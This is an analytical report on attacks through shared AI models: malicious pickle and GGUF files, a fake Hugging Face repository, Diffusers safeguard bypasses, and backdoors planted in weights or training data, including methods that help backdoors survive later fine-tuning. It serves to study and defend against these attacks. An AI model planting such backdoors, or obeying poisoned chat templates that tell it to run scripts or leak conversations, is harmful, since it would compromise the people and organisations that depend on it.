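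In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a Hugging Face repository containing two LoRA weight files. When Ali loaded the files in a controlled environment, they opened a command shell, gathered information about the computer, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. Loading an adapter in pickle format is as dangerous as loading a full model.

PyTorch has a restricted setting that accepts only grids of numbers and simple data types, and blocks the file from importing other code. An alternative file format, safetensors, stores a header that lists the name, shape and position of each grid, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to run.

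Safetensors doesn't protect the rest of the repository. The configuration, loader code, tokenizer and chat template are in separate files, any of which could be malicious. The format also doesn't detect backdoors encoded in the model's weights.

A format that stores data instead of code can still be unsafe. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in sharing methods that their makers presented as secure, and each let an attacker run arbitrary code. Some were in the Keras framework, whose recommended format describes a model in structured text and whose "safe mode" is meant to block embedded code. Software that builds a working model from such a description has to choose which functions to call, and a mistake in that step can let an attacker choose them. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading. The vulnerabilities were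 in methods that restore a whole model, so they are not evidence of a flaw in safetensors, which stores only weights.

### How flagged models spread

Hugging Face displays warnings from Protect AI, a security company that scans the site's models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced the use of 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They searched for the models' exact names in public code on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, and recorded which matching projects also published software packages. On Hugging Face, they checked the labels that link fine-tuned models to their source models and examined the code of applications that run on the site.

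| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| As the source of fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A model's name in a project's code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. The model named most often, in 976 of the 21,313 places, is a tiny one that Hugging Face published for software tests. The search also missed private code and any program that assembles a model's name while running. Although the totals include some harmless mentions, Nguyen and colleagues think they understate exposure overall.

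To find out how developers load these models, the team analyzed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 projects. They converted each file into a graph of how data and decisions flow through the code, then searched for the most common structures around a flagged model's name. This produced 809 patterns, which they reduced to 195 by removing any contained in a larger one. None of the patterns verified where a model came from or compared the model file's hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents) with a known value. Some checked a condition before loading the model, but only a practical one, such as whether a copy was already on the computer.

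This is good evidence that such checks are rare in public code, but not that nobody does them. A search for common patterns misses the few careful developers who check in other ways. It also misses a hospital that checks every model before allowing it onto its network, because those checks wouldn't appear in its application code.

The team then checked whether the code loaded flagged models in a way that would expose the reported weakness. For pickle-type weaknesses, they found 533 places where it did. In 272 of these, developers used functions that had no safeguard, and in 261 they left out or switched off an available one. Leaving it out may be harmless if the installed software version applies the safeguard by default, so the figure of 261 could overstate the danger.

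Nguyen and colleagues examine in detail a small multilingual classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative. A school could use it to sort course feedback. Protect AI flagged its pickle file as able to run code on loading, yet the model has more than 655,000 downloads. It appears in 594 places in 449 projects and in 82 applications on Hugging Face, and five projects include it in packages meant for production use. Others have fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which have switched to safetensors. A medical language model, medalpaca-7b, was also flagged and has 32 fine-tuned versions.

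Malicious pickle instructions don't normally pass from a source model to its derivatives. They run when fine-tuning software loads the weights into memory, but they aren't part of the weights, so they aren't in the new file that the software later saves. Most of the classifier's derivatives kept the risky format, but that doesn't mean they contain anything malicious. Protect AI had flagged 43 of the 419 derivatives in the study, but this alone doesn't show that they inherited anything from their source. Tampering in loader code, tokenizers and chat templates can pass to derivatives more easily, because developers usually copy these files unchanged into the adapted model's folder.

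### What a scanner flag proves

A flag means that a file matched one of the scanner's rules. It doesn't prove that the publisher meant harm or that the file would run anything on a particular organisation's computers. An honest publisher may have saved a model in a way that needs a function on the scanner's list. Nguyen and colleagues identify a way the sentiment classifier's file could run code, but they don't report that it has harmed anyone.

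The number of flagged models also depends heavily on the criteria for flagging them. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI's scans found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, three times the number in the study. The larger figure probably includes milder warnings.

A clean scan is also weak evidence that a file is safe. The tool that Hugging Face used to scan pickle files relied on a list of dangerous functions. The security company ReversingLabs reports that researchers at another firm found functions that could run code but weren't on the list. ReversingLabs itself found malicious models in damaged pickle files that the tool could not scan properly. Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so malicious code near the start can run before the loader reaches the damage. Hugging Face has added other scanners, but any scanner that searches for known dangers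 can miss new ones.

Correctly flagging a file as unsafe may not stop people from downloading it. The LoRA files that Ali examined were already flagged, but anyone could still download them.

### The false Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that detects and redacts personal data in text (The Hacker News, 2026). A hospital might use it to clean clinical notes before sharing them, perhaps on a computer that also holds the originals, which makes its users an attractive target for attackers.

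On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository on Hugging Face that impersonated an OpenAI model. The company's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository used the same model name under a different account. Its owners had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but added an instruction to run a script from the folder.

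The script first produced fake training output to look legitimate. Then a function whose name suggested a file-integrity check fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and secretly ran it. Because the command was stored elsewhere, the attackers could replace it without changing the repository. On Windows, the command eventually installed a program that took screenshots and stole saved passwords, files and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Stolen cookies can let an attacker into an account even if it requires a second login step. On macOS and Linux, the attack failed silently.

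The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence on the likes is strong, since 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. Its conclusion about the downloads is an inference, although anyone who buys fake likes has the same reason to fake downloads. Downloading the files didn't infect a computer unless the user also ran the script on Windows, so the number of victims could be a small fraction of 244,000.

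Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, several named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, with nearly identical scripts. None of this required access to OpenAI's model or account. An organisation that had carefully reviewed the real Privacy Filter could still have been infected if an employee downloaded the wrong copy.

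### The flaws in Diffusers

Some repositories need their own loader code, and Hugging Face's `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether that code may run. The setting is off by default in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Zaban and Shani (2026) reported in *FaceHugger* that a malicious repository could run code even when the setting was off.

The main error was where the developers put the check. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, the check was in the function that downloads a model, not at the point where the software loads the code. Anything that bypassed the download function therefore bypassed the check too. For example, a user who left the setting off could still run the attacker's code by taking a model from one repository and its custom code from another.

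Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains the two related flaws. In one, when a user requested no custom code, the software converted the empty setting into a file name. If the repository contained a file with that name, the software ran it, but the check didn't look for it. In the other, Diffusers fetched a model in two requests and checked only the configuration from the first, so an attacker who changed the repository between the requests could add unchecked code. The gap was about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on a user's first download of the model.

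The Hacker News (2026) attributes all three flaws to this kind of timing gap, but the other two accounts support that for only one. The other two flaws are more worrying for users because they would have worked whenever someone loaded the malicious files in the right way, while an attack that has to hit a 0.3-second gap is hard to aim at a particular hospital. Their severity scores are also higher, at 8.8 out of 10 compared with 7.5.

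Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released in early May 2026, almost three months before Zaban and Shani published their report. Organisations that still run an older version remain exposed. Zaban and Shani report roughly 200,000 installations of the library a day, which indicates how widely a flaw could spread but not how many people loaded a malicious repository. The flaws don't directly affect the language models that are the main concern here, but they show that leaving a safety setting switched off protects users only if the code enforces that choice correctly.

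### Malware in GGUF files

Organisations that run LLMs on their own hardware often use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and chat template into one file. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for tampered GGUF files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* reports five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. Despite the title, the number of victims is unknown, because one person can download a file several times.

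An account called Mir2k published two of the models. Each file had a Windows program that gives an outsider remote control of the computer, hidden after the last of the weights. A GGUF file's header specifies where each grid of weights begins and ends, and the software that runs the model ignores anything beyond them. The model therefore loaded and answered normally. (The safetensors loader would have rejected such a file, because the grids listed in the header must fill it exactly.)

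The hidden program couldn't start by itself. On 26 November the attackers replaced the chat templates with versions that instructed the model to begin every reply with a command for the user to run. The command extracted the program from the model file and started it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that anyone who had downloaded the files before that date had the malware but not the altered template. A hospital that tested one of these earlier copies would have seen nothing wrong in the model's answers, and would have been at risk only if it later updated the file.

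The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents, systems in which a model can carry out actions such as running commands. Its three models contained no hidden program, but when a user's message included a certain everyday phrase, the chat template inserted a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. In an organisation that lets agents act without approval, this could be more dangerous than the Mir2k attack because no person has to copy and run anything.

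Pillar Security (2025) had warned about this method more than a year earlier. It showed that an attacker could hide conditional instructions in a GGUF file's chat template, and that Hugging Face's website could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. In June 2025, it informed Hugging Face and the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally. Their replies indicated that they didn't consider this a vulnerability in their platforms and left users to vet the models.

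By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). KIberblick also found an identical copy of one malicious file still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. Removing a file from one hub doesn't delete copies on other sites or on users' computers.

Five models in 3.27 million is a tiny share, but the scan covered only one hub and looked for particular kinds of tampering. The publishers advertised all five as "uncensored", meaning that the models refuse few or no requests. A hospital's IT department would have little reason to want such a model, so a more likely victim is an employee experimenting on a work laptop.

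### Malicious code and malicious weights

An organisation can remove malicious code from a repository by saving only the weights as safetensors on an isolated computer, then using them with a tokenizer, chat template and loader code from a source it trusts. This would have removed the hidden program and the altered templates from the GGUF files. It would not remove a backdoor in the weights, because the copy contains the same numbers.

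Removing malicious code doesn't undo what it has already done. If the code stole a hospital's passwords from an infected computer, the attacker still has them after the hospital deletes the model. The code could also alter the hospital's own adapted models and leave harmful behaviour in weights that were originally sound.

Malware can even be hidden in a model's weights without affecting its behaviour. Düzgün cites *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that stored a malicious program in the weights' least significant digits. The model still worked because these digits have little influence on its output, and the program did nothing until other software extracted it. Quantisation would probably destroy the program by rounding those digits away.

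A poisoned chat template produces backdoor-like behaviour even when the model's weights are sound. In the tested models, a phrase in the user's message triggered this behaviour, and other messages got normal answers. A tester who ran the same weights with a clean template would find no sign of the attack, so a hospital needs to test the model with the template and software it will use.

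## Backdoors planted before adaptation

Copying a model's weights into a safe file format removes malicious code but leaves any backdoor in the weights. The attacker may be the publisher, who trained the source model to respond to a trigger, or someone who slipped documents into its training data. In experiments, later training on clean data has removed anywhere from almost none to all of a backdoor's effect. The result depends mostly on how well the attacker prepared for fine-tuning and which parts of the model the fine-tuning changed.

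### Tying a trigger to an embedding

An attacker who publishes an encoder doesn't know what people will use it for. The task heads don't exist yet, so the attacker can't train the encoder to output labels such as "routine" or "grade A", but can control the embedding it produces.

Suppose the attacker starts with a clean encoder *f*₀ and chooses a trigger *t* and a fixed embedding *e*. The attacker then trains a new encoder *f* to keep the following quantity small, averaged over ordinary texts *x*:

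‖*f*(*x*) − *f*₀(*x*)‖² + *λ* ‖*f*(*x* + *t*) − *e*‖²

Here *x* + *t* is the text with the trigger added, and *λ* sets the weight of the backdoor in training. The left-hand term keeps the embeddings of ordinary text close to those from the clean encoder, so a head trained on the new encoder is about as accurate as one trained on the clean encoder. The right-hand term pulls the embedding of every text that contains the trigger towards *e*. Neither term requires labels from any task.

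Any head that a hospital later trains on this encoder will give all notes with the trigger the same label, because they share an embedding. The attacker can't know which label that will be, because it fixed *e* before the head existed. In the two-dimensional example, the publisher could target a label only because it knew where routine notes lay.

Planting several triggers, each with its own embedding, improves the attacker's odds of producing a chosen label. With two categories and no constant term in the head, *e* and −*e* always get opposite labels, so two triggers cover both. For a classifier with eleven categories, like the Oxfordshire one, a trigger has a 1 in 11 chance of producing a particular label if each category is equally likely to be predicted for a randomly chosen embedding. The chance that at least one of 22 triggers produces that label is then 1 − (10/11)²², or about 88%.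 The attacker still has to query the finished system to find out which trigger works. A saboteur who wants errors of any kind doesn't need to do this, because assigning every note to one category makes most of the answers wrong.

A backdoor planted before adaptation is easily lost when the user retrains the whole encoder. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) tested an earlier attack called NeuBA, which ties triggers to chosen internal representations, on image encoders. One task was to spot tumours in pathology images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. After full fine-tuning, the model misclassified 15.7% of images with the trigger and 15.6% without it, so the trigger had practically no effect. The paper also cites an attack planted in layers that its designers expected users to leave frozen. That attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user trained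 every layer.

An attacker who can guess the task is much more effective. Jin and colleagues propose an attack that assumes the attacker can collect a small set of data similar to the hospital's, such as public pathology images, but never sees the hospital's data itself. The attacker trains the encoder on the real task and the backdoor together, then trains it again to suppress the backdoor before release. The downloaded encoder does not seem to respond to the trigger, but fine-tuning it on the hospital's clean data restores the backdoor.

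In the pathology test, the attacker's chosen answer was "no tumour", because a missed tumour delays treatment. With one common encoder, the trigger changed the answer from "tumour" to "no tumour" for 71.8% (± 12 points) of the tumour images. The conventional attack success rate was 91.9%, but that figure also counts images without tumours. The trigger was a faint pattern over the image, so an attacker would have to alter the image files. The experiments used only image encoders, and an equally faint pattern cannot be added to text.

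### Poisoned pretraining documents

Attackers can also plant a backdoor by publishing documents that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. Published documents can teach a model falsehoods that need no trigger, too. Earlier research on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models are safer because they train on more text, so an attacker must supply more of it to reach the same percentage.

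Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. About 250 poisoned documents compromised models of all tested sizes to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If the required percentage were constant, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed more than 5,000 for the largest.

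*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the models in the experiment had from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that the 250 documents came to roughly 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training run. That percentage implies a run of about 260 billion tokens. The paper also reports that 100 documents were generally too few to plant a backdoor.

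Adding more clean documents doesn't weaken the backdoor much, likely because they don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, so a hospital can't count on a large set of clean notes to neutralize a few hundred poisoned ones.

The planted behaviour was very simple, though. The model produced gibberish when the trigger appeared. In a hospital, this would disrupt a note-drafting tool, but staff would see at once that something was wrong. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour such as stealing data. A convincing but wrong diagnosis is probably harder to plant than gibberish and easier than data theft. The experiment makes it plausible that one person could poison a large model's pretraining, since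 almost anyone could publish 250 web pages.

### Backdoors in clinical models

The best-documented clinical example uses the same family of encoders as the Oxfordshire classifier. *BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using notes from the patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. The notes came from MIMIC-III, the Boston research database. The training set had 14,068 hospital visits and the test set had 3,107, of which 359 ended in death.

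The attackers added a short, meaningless string, the trigger, to some of the training notes and changed those notes' labels. BERT-type models contain many attention heads, which determine how much each word influences the processing of the others. The attackers also added a term to the training loss that pushed a random selection of these heads to concentrate on the trigger, while the rest worked normally.

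Accuracy is a poor measure because so few patients die that a model predicting survival for everyone would be right 88% of the time. The study therefore reports AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Encoder | AUC without backdoor | AUC with backdoor | Attack success rate |
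|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88% |
| BioRoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91% |
| BioBERT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90% |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91% |

A hospital testing any of these models on ordinary notes would have found nothing unusual, and the backdoored BioRoBERTa even scored better than the clean one.

Lyu and colleagues ran the attack on ClinicalBERT in both directions, and it succeeded 90.3% of the time in each. The result is more convincing when the trigger changes "survives" to "dies". The model was 89.1% accurate on ordinary notes, so it made about 339 errors on the test set. Even if every error had been a survivor wrongly labelled as a death, only 12% of survivors would have been mislabelled without the trigger, so the trigger must account for most of the 90%. Changing "dies" to "survives" could lead to deaths, but that result is harder to judge because a model trained mostly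 on survivors will miss many deaths without any trigger, and those misses also count as successes.

BERT, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT were clean, and the attackers added the backdoors when they fine-tuned these models to predict deaths. The 90% figure therefore applies to a hospital that downloads a finished mortality predictor and uses it unchanged. The study didn't fine-tune the backdoored models again on clean notes, so it doesn't show how much of a backdoor planted in ClinicalBERT would remain after a hospital trained its own predictor from it.

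The same applies to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, which attacked a version of BioGPT, a biomedical text generator, fine-tuned on breast cancer notes. It tested both poisoned instructions and direct edits to the model's stored associations, using questions about treatment and side effects. The triggers were clinical terms unrelated to breast cancer, so a clinician could set off the backdoor by accident, which is much less likely with a meaningless string.

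### Robots that fail on cue

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) directly tests inheritance in industrial automation. It studies vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Users normally download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on demonstrations from their own robot. The attacker in the study controls the model before its release and has no influence over it afterwards.

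The INFUSE method starts by identifying which parts of the model fine-tuning leaves mostly unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and measured how much each part changed, using the size of the weight changes, those changes weighted by their importance to the task, and the shift in the part's internal activations. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the robot's joint positions.

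They then trained only the stable parts on a mixture of normal demonstrations and demonstrations in which an everyday object was in the scene and the robot did something wrong. Finally, acting as the user, they fine-tuned the whole model on clean demonstrations of other tasks. They compared their attack with BadVLA, an earlier attack designed for an attacker who can also interfere with the user's fine-tuning.

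| Test after clean fine-tuning | Model | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO simulator | OpenVLA-7B | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| LIBERO simulator | π0.5 | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SimplerEnv simulator | SpatialVLA-4B | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| Physical robot arm | OpenVLA | 79.8% | 36.6% |

"Success" here means that the robot fails. The attack success rate is

(1 − *T*<sub>b</sub> / *T*<sub>c</sub>) × (*N*<sub>b</sub> / *N*<sub>c</sub>)

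where *T* is the share of tasks completed with the trigger object in view, *N* is the share completed without it, and the subscripts stand for the backdoored and clean models. The right-hand factor penalises an attack that also makes the robot worse at ordinary work. In one physical task, the arm had to knock an object over. The clean model managed this in 45% of trials with the trigger object present and 46% without it, while the backdoored model managed 8% and 44%. That gives (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or 78.6%.

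The physical results are less alarming than the 79.8% figure makes them seem, because the clean model completed only 29.3% of trials on average across the three tasks. When the task was to pick up an object and put it in a box, the attack lowered the completion rate from 18% to 2%. The LIBERO results are much stronger evidence, because the clean OpenVLA model completed at least 93% of trials and the trigger reduced this to between 0% and 5.4%.

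The published rates also don't distinguish a robot that misses a bottle from one that swings its arm at a person. The attackers trained the model on specific wrong movements, but the rates count only unfinished tasks. The tests used cups, bottles and boxes on a tabletop, conditions very different from those on a production line.

A further experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that INFUSE lasts because of where it plants the backdoor. INFUSE's backdoor almost always worked after clean fine-tuning. The same backdoor had an average success rate of 42.2% when planted in every part of the model, and 10.8% when planted only in the parts that fine-tuning changes most.

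### Faulty hardware code

Factories also depend on code, and LLMs increasingly help write it. The closest evidence on poisoned code for controllers comes from chip design. In *RTL-Breaker*, Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. For each targeted design, such as a memory module, they mixed 4 or 5 poisoned examples with 95 clean ones.

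The trigger words were chosen to be rare in Verilog code but natural in an engineer's request. Such a backdoor works without the attacker present, because the victim supplies the trigger in an ordinary request for the design.

Some of the resulting faults were very hard to notice. In one case, the model wrote a memory module that returned a fixed wrong value at a single address and was correct everywhere else. In another, it wrote an arbiter (a circuit that controls access to a shared resource) that favoured the wrong component for one combination of requests. A third backdoor produced an adder that always gave the right sum but used a slower design, so no test of correctness could catch it.

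A standard benchmark for Verilog code did not reveal the backdoor. The pass rate of the model with the backdoored arbiter was 0.97 times that of the clean model. Deleting all comments from the training data would remove triggers hidden there, but it also cut the pass rate by a factor of 1.62.

The poison again entered during fine-tuning, and Llama-3 itself was not compromised. An organisation would inherit the backdoor only by adopting the fine-tuned Verilog model. Industrial controllers also use programming languages other than Verilog, and engineers often test the programs on the machine itself. Such a test could expose a fault that appears in normal operation, but it would probably miss one triggered only by a rare combination of inputs.

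### Why some backdoors survive fine-tuning

A little calculus explains much of the disagreement between studies. Let *L*<sub>b</sub> be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor works reliably. Let *g*<sub>b</sub> be its gradient, the direction of weight change that raises this loss fastest, and *g*<sub>c</sub> the gradient of the loss on the user's clean data. A small training step of size *η* moves the weights by −*ηg*<sub>c</sub>, after which the backdoor's loss is approximately

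*L*<sub>b</sub> − *η* (*g*<sub>b</sub> · *g*<sub>c</sub>)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and training on clean data strengthens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, this training has no effect on the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, it gradually removes the backdoor.

The hospital example with two-number embeddings was close to the right-angle case, because fine-tuning barely moved the planted point. Real backdoors usually weaken more than this unless they are designed to last. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in each of three coding models from Alibaba's Qwen family. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model issued a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The backdoor worked every time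 at first, but after 3,000 training steps on clean software tasks it worked 8% of the time in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion one and 7% in the 30-billion one.

Developers of AI agents often follow such training with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. This did not remove the backdoor behavior that remained, and the rates afterwards were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate is based on only 100 test cases, so differences of one percentage point are noise.

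Using the formula above, Zhan and colleagues identified two properties that help a backdoor last: its strength at release and how well its gradient agrees with that of ordinary training. They then refined the backdoored models to improve both, as an attacker could before release, using data from the same field but none of the developer's own examples. The rates after clean training rose to 21%, 74% and 37%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, refining the backdoor did not reduce final performance, since both versions solved 9% of the benchmark tasks.

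Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) pursue the same idea by choosing the trigger instead of refining the model in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. Their method, P-Trojan, searches for a trigger string whose backdoor gradient aligns with the gradient of a task the attacker expects users to care about. In one test, the gradient similarity to the clean task was 0.20 for a randomly chosen trigger and 0.60 for the optimised one, where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction.

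The target task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the backdoor made the model refuse to answer. The researchers fine-tuned three small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) first on clean reviews and then on programming and mathematics problems. P-Trojan kept 99% to 100% of its original success rate throughout. A plain backdoor in the two larger models fell to between 0% and 4% after the clean reviews alone.

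That near-perfect result depended on replay, a common technique that stops a model from forgetting earlier tasks. While the models learned programming and mathematics, the researchers kept mixing in clean film reviews. Without replay, P-Trojan's success on the 1.5-billion-parameter model dropped to 67%, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 81%. This joint decline matches the study's theory, under which the backdoor is guaranteed to survive only if the model stays good at the targeted task. A hospital that trains a model on clean examples of the targeted task may therefore preserve the backdoor instead of removing it.

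The 40% result comes from *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to misbehave when the input exceeded a certain length, regardless of its content. Transformers track each token's position, so information about length is available at every layer. In a news-classification test, as few as 90 poisoned examples produced an average success rate of 91%.

In a more serious version, the model revealed its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which are often meant to be private. Wen and colleagues planted this behaviour using programming data, on which it worked every time once the input was a few tokens past the threshold. When they then fine-tuned the model on the unrelated task of classifying news, the backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The model classified news with 91.55% accuracy, practically the same as the 91.68% of a model with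 no backdoor.

The length trigger differs from P-Trojan in two ways that probably matter here. It was not optimised to survive later training. Ordinary datasets also contain long inputs with correct answers, which act as counterexamples, but they never contain a strange trigger string. A trigger that occurs naturally in the user's data is easier to set off but also easier to unlearn. In a separate test, the researchers added correctly answered examples that met the length condition to the training data. Raising their number from 20 to 100 lowered the backdoor's success rate from 98% to 95% for "at least this long" and from 97% to 78% for "exactly this long".

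| Backdoor | Later clean training | Attack success afterwards | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in layers expected to stay frozen | All layers of an image encoder | 0% | Cited by Jin and colleagues |
| Plain trigger, 1.5-billion model | Film reviews, the attacker's target task | 0% | Cui and colleagues |
| Plain trigger, 7-billion model | Software tasks | 20% | Zhan and colleagues |
| Length trigger | News classification | About 40% | Wen and colleagues |
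| P-Trojan, 1.5-billion model | Reviews, then programming and mathematics, no replay | 67% | Cui and colleagues |
| Refined for persistence, 7-billion model | Software tasks | 74% | Zhan and colleagues |
| Planted in stable parts of a robot model | Other tasks in the same simulator | 95.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| P-Trojan, 1.5-billion model | Reviews, then programming and mathematics, with replay | 100% | Cui and colleagues |

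The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the attacks' goals differ in difficulty. Making a robot fail is easier because it can fail in many ways, and a refusal is one stock sentence, but a command that steals a file has to be exactly right. This may explain some of the gap between 95% and 20%.

Even so, every backdoor that worked on more than 50% of inputs came from an attacker who had planned for the user's fine-tuning, with one partial exception. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, BadEdit changed the weights directly instead of training on poisoned examples. It never worked on more than 69% of inputs, but fine-tuning hardly weakened it in the two larger models.

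Model size did not consistently predict how long a backdoor lasted. The plain backdoor lasted longest in the smallest model in Cui and colleagues' study, but in the middle-sized model in Zhan and colleagues'. The largest model in the table has seven billion parameters, so it is also unclear how such backdoors fare in models with hundreds of billions.

Fine-tuning on clean data gives some protection against a careless attacker but very little against a careful one, and a hospital can't tell from the outside which kind it faces. Freezing the encoder and training only a head removes even this partial protection.

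### Who could supply the trigger

A fair objection is that these are laboratory attacks, in which the researchers both planted the backdoor and presented the trigger. A real attacker would have to get a poisoned model adopted and also get the trigger into its input, inside a hospital or factory that restricts outside access.

How hard it is to get a trigger into a model's input depends on who writes that input, which varies widely across the four sectors. Schools are the most exposed, because pupils write the essays that the model grades. A pupil who learned the trigger could use it and pass it on. In a law firm, much of the text in a search tool comes from other parties, including opponents in a dispute. An opponent who knew the trigger could put it in a document to keep the tool from finding that document.

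Clinicians write most of a hospital's notes, so an outsider would need an accomplice or a stolen account to put a trigger in them. An outsider might instead put the trigger in a referral letter, questionnaire or patient message, since these also enter the record and software may pass them to the same model. To trigger a backdoor in a factory robot, someone has to put an object where the robot's camera can see it. A visitor or delivery driver might be able to do that, and an employee could do it by accident if the object is a common one.

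Some backdoors activate without anyone inserting a trigger. Wen and colleagues distinguish a user who works with the attacker from one who is a victim, and tested the second case with a chatbot that could send e-mail. Once a conversation grew long enough, the backdoor made the model write a command that e-mailed it to the attacker. Below 500 tokens, this happened in 1% of trials. Above 700 tokens, the model wrote a command containing the conversation in 75% of 32 trials. A long hospital record could push a conversation past such a threshold in normal use.

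The researchers call this attack a proof of concept. It causes a leak only if the surrounding software carries out the model's commands without asking anyone for approval, so a drafting tool that can only show text to a clinician could not send the e-mail. The researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens matched.

The researchers in these studies planted their own backdoors. They neither looked for nor found one in the weights of a model in use at a hospital, school, law firm or factory. Wen and colleagues state that they didn't test any deployed commercial system, and the clinical experiments used research data. Real attackers have published models with triggers, such as the GGUF files from the timdedid account, but they put the trigger in the chat template, where anyone who opens the file can read it.

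The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. The backdoored mortality predictors matched the clean ones on ordinary notes, so a hospital using one would have no reason to investigate until someone noticed a pattern in the errors. A stronger reason to doubt that attackers use these backdoors is that most criminals have easier options. Malicious code in a download can steal passwords as soon as someone runs it, before the victim has trained or deployed anything. A backdoor in the weights suits an attacker who wants a specific wrong decision, such as a missed tumour or an undeserved pass, and can wait for it.

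## False medical facts learned from poisoned data

Poisoned data can teach a model a falsehood, for example that a safe vaccine is dangerous. Unlike a backdoor, which takes effect only when its trigger appears, the falsehood can reach anyone who asks about the subject. This makes it more widespread than a backdoor but also easier to discover, because a well-informed user who asks the right question will see the error.

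An attacker can plant a false medical fact in web text that the source model's developer collects, in the weights of a finished model, or in fine-tuning data. If the false fact is in the web text or the weights, a hospital inherits it with the source model. If it is in fine-tuning data, the hospital is exposed when it adopts a model that someone else has fine-tuned or when an attacker gains access to the hospital's own training data.

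False facts may also be easier than backdoors to correct through later training. A hospital's clean notes don't contain a backdoor's trigger, but they may well describe a drug's correct use, which contradicts a false statement about that drug. This protection is probably weakest for drugs that the notes rarely mention. *Swallowing the Poison Pills* (2025) found that fine-tuning open-weight models on text with small factual changes corrupted knowledge of rarely discussed topics more easily than knowledge of common ones. The paper suggests that a model stores common facts redundantly and rare ones only once.

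### Poisoned web data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues trained language models from scratch on the Pile, a public collection of text, after replacing a small part of it with false medical articles. Most of the Pile's medical text comes from PubMed, which outsiders can't easily alter, but a significant share comes from ordinary web pages. The names of specific drugs are among the rarest medical terms in the Pile.

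Alber and colleagues used an older OpenAI model to write the false articles, at a cost of less than $100 for 50,000. They trained one clean and six poisoned models with 1.3 billion parameters, replacing 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training data. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on much smaller doses. The smallest dose that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%, or 1 million of 100 billion tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper as saying that this dose of vaccine misinformation caused a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content". It took 2,000 articles, which would cost about $4 at that price.

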